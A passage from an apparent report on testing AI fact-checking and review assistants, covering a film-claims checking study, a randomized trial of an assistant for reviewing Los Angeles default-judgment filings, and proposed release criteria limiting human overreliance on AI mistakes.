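The FYI experiment also shows that a controlled test can miss how people choose claims to check and how they check the AI's verdicts. Participants checked an article about the film industry against a table of 1,724 films. They had automatic verdicts, a chatbot, the table itself and a chart tool, and they could choose which claims to check. They picked out 73 of the 161 claims themselves, and the AI found the rest. In 55 cases, participants opened the chart tool after seeing the AI's verdict, usually to check it.

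The researchers had planted six claims whose correct labels they knew. Across 79 verdicts on those claims, the AI matched the researchers' label 71% of the time and people matched it 76% of the time. On the two misleading claims, the AI matched it 41% of the time and people 52%. Most of the errors came from one claim, which correctly stated that dramas had the highest average rating but concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. People rated their confidence at 6.35 out of 7 on average.

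The experiment had no comparison group without the AI, so it can't show whether the AI helped or harmed. The participants were also unusually experienced with data and AI. But a release test with only plainly true and false claims would miss mistakes like the one about dramas. Developers could first run a small study like this to see which claims people choose and how they use the assistant, then use the findings to design a controlled test.

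### A test with court documents

The closest recent example of such a test comes from law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant to help a Los Angeles court review debt-collection cases in which the person sued usually hasn't responded. A reviewer must check whether the filed documents meet seven requirements, such as that the lender's claim isn't too old. For each requirement, the assistant gave a verdict and a short explanation, with quotations highlighted in the original documents.

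The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Everyone had the same 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Three people had labelled every case beforehand, and the majority label counted as correct. Average accuracy was 5.3 points higher with the assistant (p = 0.0001), and people spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Their confidence was also slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

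Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly all the requirements were met. The table combines all seven, using counts calculated from the paper's figures. Discernment here is the share of defects caught minus the share of sound requirements wrongly rejected.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Defects caught | Sound requirements rejected | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% | 75% | 11% | 64 points |
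| Students with the assistant | 94% | 84% | 6% | 78 points |
| Someone who approves everything | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Approving every requirement unread would have been as accurate as using the assistant. The discernment figures are better evidence for the assistant, because students who used it caught more defects and also rejected fewer sound requirements, which a change in scepticism alone would not explain. But there were few defects, and students caught about 75 of the 89 with the assistant and 67 without it.

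The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Students using it did about a point better than if they had copied its answers, but that difference wasn't shown to be significant. Worledge and colleagues found that students using the AI caught most of its mistakes, but tended to do slightly worse on the requirements it got wrong than students without it. Each group judged only about 100 of those requirements, which by the earlier formula is enough to detect a fall of roughly 20 points but not 10.

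An evidence-only group would have shown whether highlighted quotations were enough by themselves. The time limit may also have affected the comparison, because any requirement a student hadn't reached counted as met. Most requirements were in fact met, so running out of time could raise a slow reviewer's accuracy while hiding the defects she had missed.

The students without AI were also a stronger baseline than the court. They had a checklist and ten minutes, while the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The assistant might therefore help the court more than it helped the students, or people in a hurry might follow it more blindly. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could also show whether people's reliance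 on the assistant changes as they use it.

### Release criteria and what they cost

The first criterion for release should be that people judge claims better with the assistant than without it, as measured by both truth discernment and the area under the curve after reweighting. The developer should also publish the AI's own score, so that readers can see whether people would have done better by copying it. Requiring people to beat the AI's score would block almost every assistant in the experiments so far, including many that helped.

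People should also judge claims better with the full assistant than with its sources alone. If they don't, the developer should release the version that shows sources without a verdict. Sources take longer to read than an explanation, though, and some users would probably switch to a rival that gave them an answer.

Overreliance needs its own limit, because average accuracy can be good even when people follow the assistant's mistakes. For claims about health, voting or the law, a reasonable rule is that people's accuracy on claims the AI gets wrong should fall by no more than 10 points. The developer has to show that a larger fall is unlikely, since a small test can miss one. If the true fall were 5 points, ruling out a fall of 10 would take about 1,560 judgements per group, four times as many as the basic test, before any allowance for repeated answers or differences between claims. In the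 earlier comparison, the assistants that gave a single verdict caused falls of 13 to 32 points, so they would all fail.

Applying that rule to every subject would keep some useful assistants from the public. For ordinary claims, the developer could instead require that people lose at most one correct judgement per 100 claims to overreliance. An assistant that is wrong on 5% of claims and lowers people's accuracy on those claims by 14 percentage points would pass, because people would lose 0.7 correct judgements per 100 claims. But they would remain poorly protected when the assistant is wrong, and a popular assistant would give many of them the same false belief. The developer should also set a limit for claims where the assistant is unsure, since an uncertain answer shouldn't leave people less accurate than no answer.

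The later test without AI is harder to require before release. A month's delay is long for a company that updates its models often, and some participants won't return. It would be more practical to release the assistant once it passes the other tests, finish the later test while people are using it, and commit in advance to changing the product if unaided accuracy falls by more than 5 points compared with the no-help group. With this approach, some users might lose skill in the meantime.

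Paying 1,100 people for two sessions would cost a modest sum, about $22,000 at the $10 per session that the FYI participants received. Checking the claims may cost more. Worledge and colleagues' annotators took about 14 minutes per case. At that rate, having three people check each of 800 claims would take 560 hours of skilled work. The developer would have to repeat much of this after each major update, because news claims go out of date and a new model will make different mistakes.
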